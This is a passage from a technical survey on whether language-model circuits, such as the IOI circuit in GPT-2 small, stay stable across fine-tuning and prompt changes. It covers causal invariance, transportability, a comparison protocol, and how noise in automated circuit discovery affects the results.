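*Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) comes close to such a test for changes of prompt. It separates the activation at the final token into a part that stays the same across paraphrases and a remainder, then swaps the stable part between prompts. Swaps between paraphrases left the models' next-token probabilities almost unchanged, while swaps between prompts with different meanings changed them considerably. This is evidence that the stable part plays a causal role, but the experiment did not test what happens when the weights change. *Against All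 Likelihood* (2026) applies the idea to outputs. It treats the context of a question, such as a persona or a language, as the environment, and proposes asking the model what its answers in different contexts have in common. An answer could be invariant in this sense even if a different mechanism produced it in each context.

### Why fine-tuning is a special environment

A new environment can change a system's inputs or the way the system responds to them. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) gives the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The stations' altitudes differ between the two countries, so their temperature records differ too, but the expected temperature at a given altitude should be nearly the same in both. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) calls a change in the causes "cause variability"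 and a change in the process that turns causes into effects "mechanism variability".

New prompts produce cause variability. The weights stay the same, so every component computes the same function. If patching a head has a smaller effect on the new prompts, the head is receiving different inputs or other components are contributing more to the output. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so running the same prompts through the starting model and the tuned model introduces mechanism variability.

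ICP assumes that the target's own mechanism stays the same, but fine-tuning can change it, for instance by altering how late layers respond to the name movers. If it does, the true causes fail the invariance test. Peters and colleagues show that, under some conditions, ICP's output will still contain only direct or indirect causes of the target, even if a wrong set passes. But the output may well be empty, which is little help in finding out what fine-tuning did.

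A failed test is more informative when the researcher has already shown by patching that the components drive the behaviour in the starting model. In ordinary ICP, rejecting a set means it is not the complete set of causes. Here the researcher knows the components were causes before fine-tuning, so if their relation to the output then changes by more than measurement error, some mechanism has changed.

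The next task is to find out which one. A feature has components that write it, by adding it to the stream, and later components that read it. Fine-tuning can change either. Suppose that a feature marks which name is a repeat, and that two differently tuned models both show half the original effect:

| Model | Average value of the feature | Logit difference gained per unit | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
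| Starting model | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Tuned model A | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Tuned model B | 2.0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Behaviour alone cannot distinguish A from B. In A, the network writes the feature more weakly, and a probe for it would show lower values. In B, the network reads the feature more weakly, and the probe would show nothing unusual even though the feature has half its former influence.

To test how each model writes a feature, the researcher runs the same prompts through both models and records the feature's activations. The researcher then tests how each model reads the feature by setting it to the same values in both and measuring how the output changes. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) includes a small experiment of the second kind, which applies one intervention on a feature for Spanish language and culture to Gemma 2 2B and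 its instruction-tuned version.

Both tests work only if the feature has kept its direction. If the components that write and read it have moved together to a new direction, both tests will wrongly show that the feature has weakened. The researcher should therefore search for the feature again in the tuned model before concluding that it has weakened.

### Do changes affect only a few mechanisms?

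Fine-tuning usually alters a great many weights slightly, so it is nearly always true that something changed. A test is more useful if the important changes are confined to a few components. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis gives a reason to expect this. As *Towards Causal Representation Learning* puts it, small changes in a distribution tend to affect only some of the factors in

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

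Each factor describes one mechanism, the way a variable depends on its direct causes. The hypothesis is based on the principle of independent mechanisms. Under this principle, mechanisms are modular, and knowing one gives no information about the others.

The weather station example shows why it matters to choose the right factors. Altitude causes temperature, so the causal factors are the distribution of altitudes and the distribution of temperature given altitude. Moving from Austria to Switzerland changes only the distribution of altitudes. If we instead used the distribution of temperatures and the distribution of altitude given temperature, both would change.

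Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) turn this observation into a method in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*. For each candidate graph, they count how many of its factors change between each pair of environments. They prove that the true graph has the lowest count, and that with enough sparsely changing environments it is very likely to be the only graph with that count. They also explain that one cannot apply ICP to every variable in turn, because this would require every variable's mechanism to stay fixed, leaving no changes to learn from.

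The direction of the arrows in a network is already known, because information flows from earlier layers to later ones, but the practice of counting changes pair by pair still applies. Suppose the first stage of fine-tuning alters only the S-inhibition heads and the second alters only the name movers. Pooling the three checkpoints would show that both groups changed, while comparing each checkpoint with the next would show a single change at each stage and the order in which they happened.

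Whether fine-tuning changes only a few mechanisms has to be tested, and there are reasons to doubt it. Training adjusts all the components together to reduce a single loss, so when one head changes, the others receive a different training signal and may adapt to it. Independent mechanisms would not adapt in this way. A small change in the weights can also have a large effect on the computation, or none. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) handles such uncertainty with a sparsity prior, which gives each mechanism a low expected probability of changing but lets the data outweigh it. It seems right to treat the hypothesis the same way here, looking first for a few changed components but not reporting that only a few changed merely because the method assumed it.

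### When a result carries over without a new experiment

Researchers can't rerun every patching experiment on every prompt that users might send. The theory of transportability addresses the general form of this problem. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) defines transportability as a licence to transfer causal effects from a population where researchers ran experiments to one where they can only observe.

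The researcher starts with a causal graph and marks every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. The marked graph is called a "selection diagram". *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) describes the task as deciding whether the populations' similarities outweigh their differences. According to *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), a causal effect is transportable exactly when it can be rewritten so that the differences appear only in terms that need no intervention. The researcher then needs only observational data from the new population.

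The simplest case is reweighting. Suppose that ablating a certain head lowers the logit difference by 2.0 on short prompts and by 0.5 on long ones. The researcher's test set contains equal numbers of both, so the average effect is 1.25. If 90% of users' prompts are long, the expected effect in use is

0.1 × 2.0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65

No further ablation is necessary, only a count of long and short prompts. The calculation is valid if the weights are the same, length is the only relevant difference, and the test set covered both kinds of prompt. It fails if users' prompts also differ in another way that affects the head's behavior, such as language.

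Fine-tuning may change the head itself, so the mark goes on the head. The effects of 2.0 and 0.5 may no longer hold, and reweighting them cannot give the right answer. The researcher must repeat the experiment on the tuned model or have evidence that neither the head nor anything that responds to it has changed. Anyone with the weights can usually repeat the experiment, so the theory is most useful for predicting effects on prompts nobody has collected yet.

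It also encourages researchers to state limits more exactly. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Researchers who warn that a circuit might not generalise are declaring a threat. To state a licensing assumption, they would have to specify which components must compute the same functions, and which properties of the prompts must stay the same, for the result to hold.

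### How strong a claim the evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many interpretability findings fail to generalise because the original claims were stronger than the evidence. They sort claims and evidence by computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. They illustrate this rule with refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request.

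- Association: the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse. This shows that one can decode refusal from that layer. It doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer might influence both.
- Intervention: replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses. This shows that the intervention works under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).
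- Counterfactual: for one particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded, a certain change to the activations would have made the model refuse. This concerns a single run of the model, and extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions.

The top two rungs are closer together in a network than in medicine. A doctor cannot give the same patient both treatments under identical conditions, but a researcher can run the same prompt twice and change only one activation. Joshi and colleagues maintain that patching lacks the structural model that a true counterfactual needs, but they list as an open question when the two coincide. Rerunning the prompt seems to be enough to test a claim about a specific activation, because the network has no hidden circumstances to hold fixed. Testing a claim such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful" first requires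 establishing which activations amount to recognising harm.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often claims go beyond their evidence. They assigned one rung to each claim's wording and one to the method behind it. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%) had wording on a higher rung than the method. The gap was one rung for 76 of these, typically because researchers used patching and then wrote of "the circuit", which can imply that there is no other. The gap was two rungs for the other 23, for example when researchers described a probe's success as showing that a model "encodes" something.

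The exact percentage deserves little weight. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main annotations under human oversight. When seven models classified the same claims with a fixed prompt, the share with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%, and their agreement about the wording fell short of the standard Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. Treating phrases like "the circuit" as mere convention lowers the main figure to 47%. The coding rules also place "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but in their checklist for other researchers, Joshi and colleagues place it under association. They also warn against citing the result as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

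The score also misses overgeneralization, the kind of overstatement that matters most for stability. It compares the type of claim with the type of evidence, so a paper that reports patching one model on one set of prompts and then describes language models in general can have no gap. The checklist does cover this, because researchers using it state which models and inputs a claim applies to and what they varied to test it.

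A claim of stability also requires a definition of sameness. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways that parts of two models might correspond. Three of them (function, position and geometry) roughly match the functional, structural and geometric senses of sameness. The other two are developing at the same point in training and interacting with other components in the same way.

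Trott compared where and when attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token emerged in nine training runs of each of four sizes of Pythia model. The runs differed in their random starting weights. In all four sizes, these heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, and a single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variation in how strongly the leading head attended to the previous token. The heads' positions varied much more, which is unsurprising for separately trained models because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. A fine-tuned model inherits its head numbering from the starting model, so a change of position after fine-tuning is more meaningful.

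When comparing the algorithms that model variants use, Sun and Toneva define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

### A protocol

A researcher who wants to know whether a circuit survived fine-tuning could proceed as follows.

1. **Fix the claim.** State the behaviour, the sense of sameness, the score and the result that would count against the claim. For example: "On IOI prompts, the circuit from the starting model will score within 0.10 of a newly discovered circuit in the tuned model, with mean ablation." Settling this before looking at the results prevents a retreat from "the same circuit" to "a similar algorithm" after a poor score.

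2. **Choose the environments.** Change one thing at a time. To study the weights, run identical prompts through both models; to study the prompts, keep the model fixed. Include some prompts that separate signals which normally occur together, such as the repeated name and its position. Add a placebo, a copy of the starting model that has had the same amount of further training on unrelated text. If the circuit changes as much in the placebo, the change is not specific to the fine-tuning in question.

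3. **Measure the noise floor.** Search for the circuit again in the unchanged starting model, using a fresh sample of equivalent prompts, and see how much the scores differ. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that swapping in different examples of the same concept can yield a substantially different circuit. Without this step, a researcher may attribute to fine-tuning a difference that comes from the sample. A circuit for an unrelated task makes a second control. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) argues that a circuit which turns up for any task reveals little about a particular one, and the same applies to transfer. If the unrelated circuit scores as well in the tuned model as the old IOI circuit, a high score is no evidence that the IOI mechanism survived.

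4. **Cross the circuits with the weights.** Find one circuit in the starting model and another in the tuned model. Score both in both models, which gives four numbers. A circuit here is a list of edges, so the researcher can apply it to either set of weights. Calculate the replacement activations for ablation separately in each model, because averages from one may be unusual inputs for the other. (Copying activations from one model into the other is a different and more demanding test.)

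5. **Test for equivalence within a margin.** A standard significance test begins by assuming that there is no difference. If it finds none, the circuits may be equivalent or the sample may be too small. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher chooses the largest difference that would be unimportant, then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the actual difference. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the two are equivalent at the 5% significance level.

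Sun and Toneva likewise start from the hypothesis that two models do *not* share an interpretation. They also show why a similarity score needs a control. Within GPT-2, general next-token prediction scored 0.48 for equivalence with identifying parts of speech. They used this score as a baseline and looked for kinds of token that scored clearly higher, such as sentence-ending punctuation.

The margin also matters when samples are large. A researcher can easily generate thousands of prompts, and with enough of them a standard test will detect differences too small to be important.

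### A worked example

Suppose that a researcher follows these steps and obtains the following faithfulness scores, with a noise floor of 0.05:

| | Starting model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Old circuit (found in the starting model) | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| New circuit (found in the tuned model) | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The useful comparisons are within columns. In the right-hand column, the new circuit scores 0.91, so a circuit of this size can describe the tuned model well. The old circuit's fall from 0.92 to 0.60 along the top row therefore can't be explained by the lack of such a circuit. In the tuned model, the old circuit scores 0.31 below the new one, about six times the noise floor, so it is no longer enough. In the starting model, the new circuit scores only 0.04 below the old one, less than the noise floor.

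The new circuit therefore works in both models and the old one only in the starting model. The natural reading is that fine-tuning extended the mechanism: the tuned model uses most of the original parts and has come to depend on others as well. Other patterns would suggest other histories:

| Old circuit in the tuned model | New circuit in the starting model | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The circuits are interchangeable |
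| Fails | Works | The mechanism was extended |
| Works | Fails | The mechanism was reduced, and some original parts are no longer needed |
| Fails | Fails | The mechanism was replaced or heavily reorganised |

These readings are hypotheses that the four scores alone do not prove. GPT-2 small has backup heads that can take over from the name movers. Suppose the starting model already had two independent routes to the answer, and fine-tuning disabled the first. The old circuit, which follows the first route, would fail in the tuned model, while the new circuit, which follows the second, would work in both models. An extended mechanism would produce the same pattern of scores.

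The two cases differ in how many edges the old and new circuits share. If the old circuit has 100 edges and the new one has 130, of which 92 are shared, the extension is plausible. If they share only five, the model has probably switched routes. In the first case, the researcher can test the 38 added edges by removing them from the new circuit. This should lower its score in the tuned model to about 0.60 and make little difference in the starting model. To control for size, the researcher can add 38 random edges to the old circuit. If that also raises its score in the tuned model to about 0.9, the improvement doesn't depend on the particular edges in the new circuit.

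The small difference in the starting model also needs an equivalence test. Suppose the researcher chose a margin of 0.10 in advance. With 500 prompts, a shortfall of 0.04 might have a 90% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.07, which lies within the margin and supports equivalence. With 30 prompts, the same shortfall might have an interval from −0.08 to 0.16. A standard test would then find no significant difference, even though the new circuit could still be worse by more than the margin.

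Finally, the researcher should report the logit differences alongside the percentages, because faithfulness only compares a circuit with the full model it came from. If fine-tuning has nearly destroyed the behaviour, the full model's logit difference will be small, and a circuit can score 0.9 by reproducing most of that small difference.

### Explaining the change itself

The crossed scores show what happened to a circuit, but they do not show that this caused the change in the model's behaviour. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that researchers should explain the change in behaviour itself. In their example, three successive versions of a medical assistant correctly advise users to seek urgent help 85%, 90% and 20% of the time. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, only the drop from 90% to 20% counts as a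 shift. Analysing the last version alone might reveal that it gives weight to words like "mild" and "wait", but not whether the earlier versions did too.

Ciaperoni and colleagues also consider it insufficient to compare two such analyses, because models can differ in many ways that have no bearing on the behaviour, and some of the differences would have appeared after any further training. They propose ten requirements for a good explanation of a change. Several match steps of the protocol, including measurements under matched conditions, robustness to paraphrased prompts and placebo controls. They also want explanations to make predictions that interventions can test. In the worked example, the obvious intervention is to disable the 38 added edges in the tuned model and see whether its new behaviour disappears while its other abilities remain. They also recommend examining intermediate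 checkpoints to find out when the responsible change first appeared, since edges that became important only after the behaviour had shifted cannot have caused the shift.

Their approach begins only once behaviour has changed by more than the threshold. A tuned model that still answers "Mary" on ordinary IOI sentences, but now relies on the repeated name instead of its position, would not cross that threshold. Finding that kind of change requires testing the mechanism even when the behaviour looks the same.

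## How much apparent change comes from the method of finding circuits?

The circuit an automated search finds depends on the sample of prompts and the search settings, so two searches of the same model can return different circuits. If the circuits found before and after fine-tuning differ by no more than this variation, the difference can't be attributed to fine-tuning.

### How small differences become different circuits

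Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit largely by hand. Most recent studies use an algorithm that scores the edges and keeps the important ones. ACDC (automated circuit discovery) goes through the edges one at a time, replacing each edge's activation with the one from a corrupted prompt and deleting the edge if the model's output changes by less than a threshold. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster because it estimates the effect of every edge at once from gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as an activation changes. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradients at several points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. Researchers then average each edge's score over all the prompts and keep the edges with the highest scores.

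This last step either keeps an edge or drops it. Suppose the cutoff is 0.100, and two edges score 0.101 and 0.099. On a new sample of prompts, their scores may swap. The new circuit would then lose one edge and gain the other, even though the scores had barely changed.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much variation arises at each stage of finding a circuit. They first calculated the exact patching effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean, so even exact measurements vary considerably. EAP's estimates were noisier, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean.

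They then searched for circuits repeatedly in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which the model completes a date with a later year. They varied the prompts in three ways:

- Bootstrap resampling, which draws 100 new datasets from the original one, repeating some prompts and leaving others out, gave circuits with a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.56.
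- Fresh datasets from the same generator gave 0.79.
- Paraphrased prompts gave 0.80.

Surprisingly, resampling one dataset changed the circuits more than collecting new data did. This may be partly because many of the bootstrap circuits were poor. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, they gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from fresh datasets. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on only 11% of prompts, and their similarity was 0.67. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, their similarity was 1.00, meaning that every search returned the same circuit.

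The settings of the search mattered at least as much. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, two versions of EAP-IG returned circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges (a similarity of 0.086), although each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once in GPT-2 small, 330 searches selected 464 of the model's 32,491 edges at least once, and the edge selected most often was missing from 8.5% of the circuits.

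They recommend that researchers publish the average similarity between circuits from at least 100 bootstrap samples, show how the results depend on the settings, and vary the corruption used for patching. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average similarity is above 0.8. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their table of bootstrap results, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small would meet this threshold.

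### Better estimates remove some of the noise

Some of this variation is measurement error. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of it to the formula that EAP-IG uses. As the input moves in steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's activation by the average gradient. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies the change in each step by the gradient at that step and adds up the results:

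EAP-IG score = (total change in activation) × (average gradient)

CEAP score = Σ (change in activation during step k) × (gradient at step k)

Suppose the activation rises by 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 1, and by 0.1 in the second, where the gradient is 5. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 1.0 × 3 = 3.0, although the gradient was high only while the activation barely moved. CEAP multiplies the change in each step by the gradient in that step and adds the results, which gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4.

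Wu and colleagues compared CEAP with EAP-IG on GPT-2 and Pythia models, using four samples of 1,000 prompts for each test. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, and reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well. CEAP still found different circuits for differently worded prompts, and Wu and colleagues attribute these differences to the model itself.

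They also found that faithfulness scores for single prompts can be erratic. On one subject-verb prompt, a 31-edge circuit missed the ideal score of 1 by 0.27, while some larger circuits missed it by about 80. Such extreme scores mostly came from prompts on which the full model barely distinguished the clean input from the corrupted one, because faithfulness divides by the size of that distinction. If the full model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.11, faithfulness is 11, although the two effects differ by only 0.10.

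### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Differences in edges matter less if the circuits do the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a task in which the model should always need the same computation. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five again. The model has to predict the target, because it followed those five words the first time.

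They drew the words from four bands of frequency in Pythia's training data, matching the bands for word length. A fifth condition mixed all four. In each of five Pythia models, they ran ACDC on three independent samples from each condition, which gave 75 circuits. They then compared circuits from the same band with circuits from different bands, and tested each circuit on every band.

| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
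|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits for the same band have a similarity of 0.39, and two circuits for different bands have a similarity of 0.37. The low similarity between bands therefore doesn't by itself show that the model copies rare and common words by different means. Word frequency does affect which edges ACDC picks, since the difference between same-band and different-band similarity is statistically reliable in every model, but the effect is much smaller than the variation between repeated searches. That variation had no visible effect on performance, since a circuit from one sample scored between 99% and 102% as well on another sample from the same band.

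Most of the circuits' shared ability comes from edges that ACDC finds repeatedly. Edges present in at least three of the five conditions reproduce at least 99% of the full circuit's accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges present in all five reproduce only 14% in Pythia-1.4B, because requiring all five excludes any edge that a single search happened to miss. Researchers can likewise clean up a noisy result by running the search several times and keeping the edges that most runs select.

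Bayat Makou and colleagues also started from the edges common to all conditions and added further edges from one band's circuit. The gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on that circuit's own band. (They describe the additions as edges unique to one band. However, the gains equal the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuit, so the test seems to have added every remaining edge.)

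Two results fit less well. First, circuits for rarer words did better on common words (92% in Pythia-1.4B) than circuits for common words did on rarer ones (72%), probably because ACDC returned larger circuits for rare words, and these contained most of the edges in the smaller ones. Second, circuits had a small but significant advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on their own band. This advantage disappeared with zero ablation and was no longer significant with mean ablation, so Bayat Makou and colleagues think it came from the original ablation method. That explanation is less convincing for the three largest models, because zero ablation reduced their accuracy to near chance, where an advantage would be hard to detect.

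#### Swapping activations between bands

Edge overlap and accuracy don't show what the activations contain, so Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this more directly with an interchange intervention. They ran the model on a prompt with words from one band, copied the residual stream at the final position, and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another band. If both bands use the same format, the model should output the first prompt's target.

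The swap worked at least 94% of the time in models above 70 million parameters, and success rates for swaps between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. In the three smallest models, however, the swap was in the last layer. By then the stream at the final position contains almost everything that determines the output, so a swap should work even if the earlier steps differ. The results for Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B are more informative because two or more layers remained after the swap.

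#### Could the tests have detected different mechanisms?

A test for stable mechanisms is useful only if it can also detect different ones, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two different solutions. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, disabling attention heads harmed copying but not recall, and disabling MLP blocks harmed recall but not copying, which confirmed that the two rules used different components.

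The circuits ACDC found for the two rules had a similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches under one rule. More importantly, adding the edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. The same tests found one mechanism for all the frequency bands, so they can therefore distinguish two mechanisms from one, at least when the two are as different as copying and recall.

The tests could still miss subtler differences. The smallest own-band advantage they had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC also kept or removed each edge at all token positions at once, so it could not detect two bands using the same edge at different positions. It also could not separate features that share a component. In a smaller study of subject-verb agreement, circuits with different edges again transferred well. However, both tasks are simple,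 and all the models belong to one family.

#### Edges and components give different answers

The result also depends on which edges a researcher keeps when testing a circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the search selected. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. If the search selects one of a head's 50 outgoing edges, source-level evaluation keeps all 50.

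Source-level evaluation, which tests whole components rather than only the selected edges, can make an incomplete circuit look excellent. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, for the edges common to all conditions, it raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 in Pythia-1.4B, from about 12% to 97%. A study of fine-tuning that uses this method could therefore report that an old circuit still works when much of the accuracy comes from unselected edges.

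### Backup routes

A model can have several valid circuits because it can produce the same answer in several ways. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup name mover heads take over when the main name mover heads are disabled. Bayat Makou and colleagues relate their results to this kind of compensation, which McGrath and colleagues named the "Hydra effect".

Redundancy makes the outcome of a search depend on small details, such as the order in which it tests routes. If routes A and B can each supply the answer alone, a search that tests A first will delete it, because B still supplies the answer. The search will then keep B, because removing it too would destroy the behaviour. Testing B first would have left A instead. The two circuits would perform equally well but share none of the edges that make up these routes, and neither would show that the model has both.

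Small differences between prompts can also change which edges ACDC selects. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked the edges by EAP-IG scores, those unique to one band tended to fall near or below the cutoff for a circuit of that size, while the edges common to all bands ranked well above it. We would expect this pattern if ACDC were choosing among nearly interchangeable edges. It does not prove that the model contains several complete, independent routes, which would require disabling entire circuits and checking whether others can replace them. Méloux and colleagues note that circuits may vary from search to search because the data cannot single out one circuit even in principle, or because the samples are small and the estimates rough.

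After fine-tuning, a slight shift in the balance between two routes could therefore make the search return a different one than before, although the model could still use both.

### How much overlap should we expect?

Jaccard similarity is hard to interpret without a point of comparison. One option is the overlap expected by chance. Suppose a model has n edges, and two random sets each contain a share q of them. On average they have q²n edges in common. Together they contain 2qn edges, minus the q²n counted twice. For a large model, the expected similarity is therefore about

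q²n / (2qn − q²n) = q / (2 − q)

If each circuit has 5% of the edges, the similarity expected by chance is 0.05 / 1.95, or 0.026. If each has 51.6%, it is 0.516 / 1.484, or 0.35. A similarity of 0.35 would therefore be evidence of shared structure only for the small circuits, since the large ones would be expected to reach it by chance.

However, above-chance similarity doesn't show that two circuits are mostly the same. ACDC kept about 2.8% of the edges in Pythia-1.4B, so random sets of that size would have a similarity of about 0.014. Circuits from repeated searches had a similarity of 0.39, about 27 times higher, yet most of the edges in the two circuits combined appeared in only one of them. Circuits for unrelated tasks may also be more similar than chance, since some edges matter for almost any output and a search that keeps only connected paths has fewer sets to choose from.

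Repeated searches of the unchanged model, which the protocol uses to measure the noise floor, give a better baseline than chance. Suppose the circuits found before and after fine-tuning have a similarity of 0.40, and chance would give 0.03. This shows that the circuits overlap more than chance would predict, but not whether fine-tuning changed them. If repeated searches of the starting model give a similarity of 0.42, there is little sign that fine-tuning changed anything, but if they give 0.80, it probably did.

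The researcher should run the repeated searches on both models, with the same settings and sample sizes as the main comparison, because fine-tuning might make circuits easier or harder to find without changing the mechanism. Méloux and colleagues found no large difference of this kind between Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. With bootstrap resampling, the similarities were 0.42 and 0.33 on the greater-than task, 0.39 and 0.34 on IOI, and 0.66 and 0.69 on subject-verb agreement.

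Even with a good baseline, a real but modest change in the edges will be difficult to see if an unchanged model scores only 0.39 against itself. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend using at least five samples per condition for models with a billion parameters or more, and testing whether each circuit works in the other condition before drawing conclusions about mechanisms.

### Models trained from different random starts

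Searching the same model repeatedly shows how much the circuits found vary, while retraining the same architecture from different random weights shows how much the model itself can vary. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares attention heads layer by layer across such training runs, for transformers of various sizes.

Heads in the middle layers were the least consistent from run to run, and this inconsistency was greater in deeper models. In the deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to be more important to the model than others in the same layer. The residual stream was comparatively stable. Weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, made the heads considerably more consistent.

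These differences between independently trained models are real, unlike those that come from the search, so a circuit found in one training run may not exist in another. But they would be a poor noise floor for measuring the effects of fine-tuning, because fine-tuning starts from the existing weights. A fine-tuned model could change a great deal and still be more similar to its starting model than two independently trained models are to each other.

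### Putting guarantees on an intervention's effect

Even after a researcher has chosen a circuit, sampling error affects the estimate of how well it works. The usual confidence interval assumes that the researcher chose the number of prompts in advance. But researchers often check the results as they arrive and stop when the answer seems clear, which makes false conclusions more likely. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this with confidence sequences, which are intervals designed to remain valid however often the researcher checks the results.

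The researcher first specifies which prompts and interventions the claim covers and defines a score between 0 and 1. The quantity to estimate is the average score over all of them. The simplest sequence gives the estimate after n tests a margin of

√( ln(2/δₙ) / 2n ), where δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

δ is the acceptable chance of error, such as 0.05. Each sample size gets a small part, δₙ, and the parts add up to δ, so the chance that the interval is *ever* wrong is at most 5%. With 2,000 tests, the margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a similar interval with a fixed sample size.

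A second method gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. In this method, a hypothetical gambler bets against each possible value of the average. If the value is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money. The method therefore rules out any value for which the gambler reaches that amount.

Asiaee applied both methods to IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. The score was the share of lost performance recovered when the model ran on a corrupted prompt but the circuit's heads received their activations from the clean one. A circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2% on average. The betting method needed 102 tests to establish that the true average was at least 90%, while the simpler method needed 1,875. After 2,000 tests, the margin was about 0.005 for the betting method and about 0.070 for the simpler one.

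A circuit of only three name mover heads recovered 96.4%. This probably reflects how the score works more than how much the rest of the circuit matters, because the name movers come at the end of the process and restoring their output also restores the result of the earlier steps. Asiaee notes that the method cannot determine whether the chosen score captures the right causal structure.

The guarantee also covers only the specified interventions. In a separate test on a network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee compared the network with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, and replaced some of those units' activations with activations from another image. The two versions agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being replaced, but only 69% when the chance was 50%.

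Asiaee recommends comparing two circuits by testing both on the same prompts with the same interventions and calculating an interval for the difference. Chance variation that affects both circuits then largely cancels out. A researcher could compare the old and new circuits in a tuned model this way, provided the test prompts are separate from those used to find the circuits. A researcher who tries many circuits and reports the best must also correct for that selection, for instance by dividing the 5% chance of error among all the candidates.

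## Does a circuit found on one kind of prompt explain the behaviour on others?

Repeating a search on similar prompts shows how reliably a method finds a circuit, but not whether the circuit explains what the model does when the same task comes in a different form. The IOI circuit was a natural test case for the second question because its supposed algorithm implies which prompts it should fail on.

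### The IOI circuit on prompts that should defeat it

The IOI algorithm gives no answer when both names repeat, and Wang and colleagues had already found that GPT-2 small does worse on such prompts. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) compared the full model with the original 26-head circuit on two kinds of prompt, using 200 of each. DoubleIO inserts a remark such as "Mary was happy" before John gives Mary the drink, so each name occurs twice. TripleIO adds another sentence about Mary, so her name occurs three times. The paper defines faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

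| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

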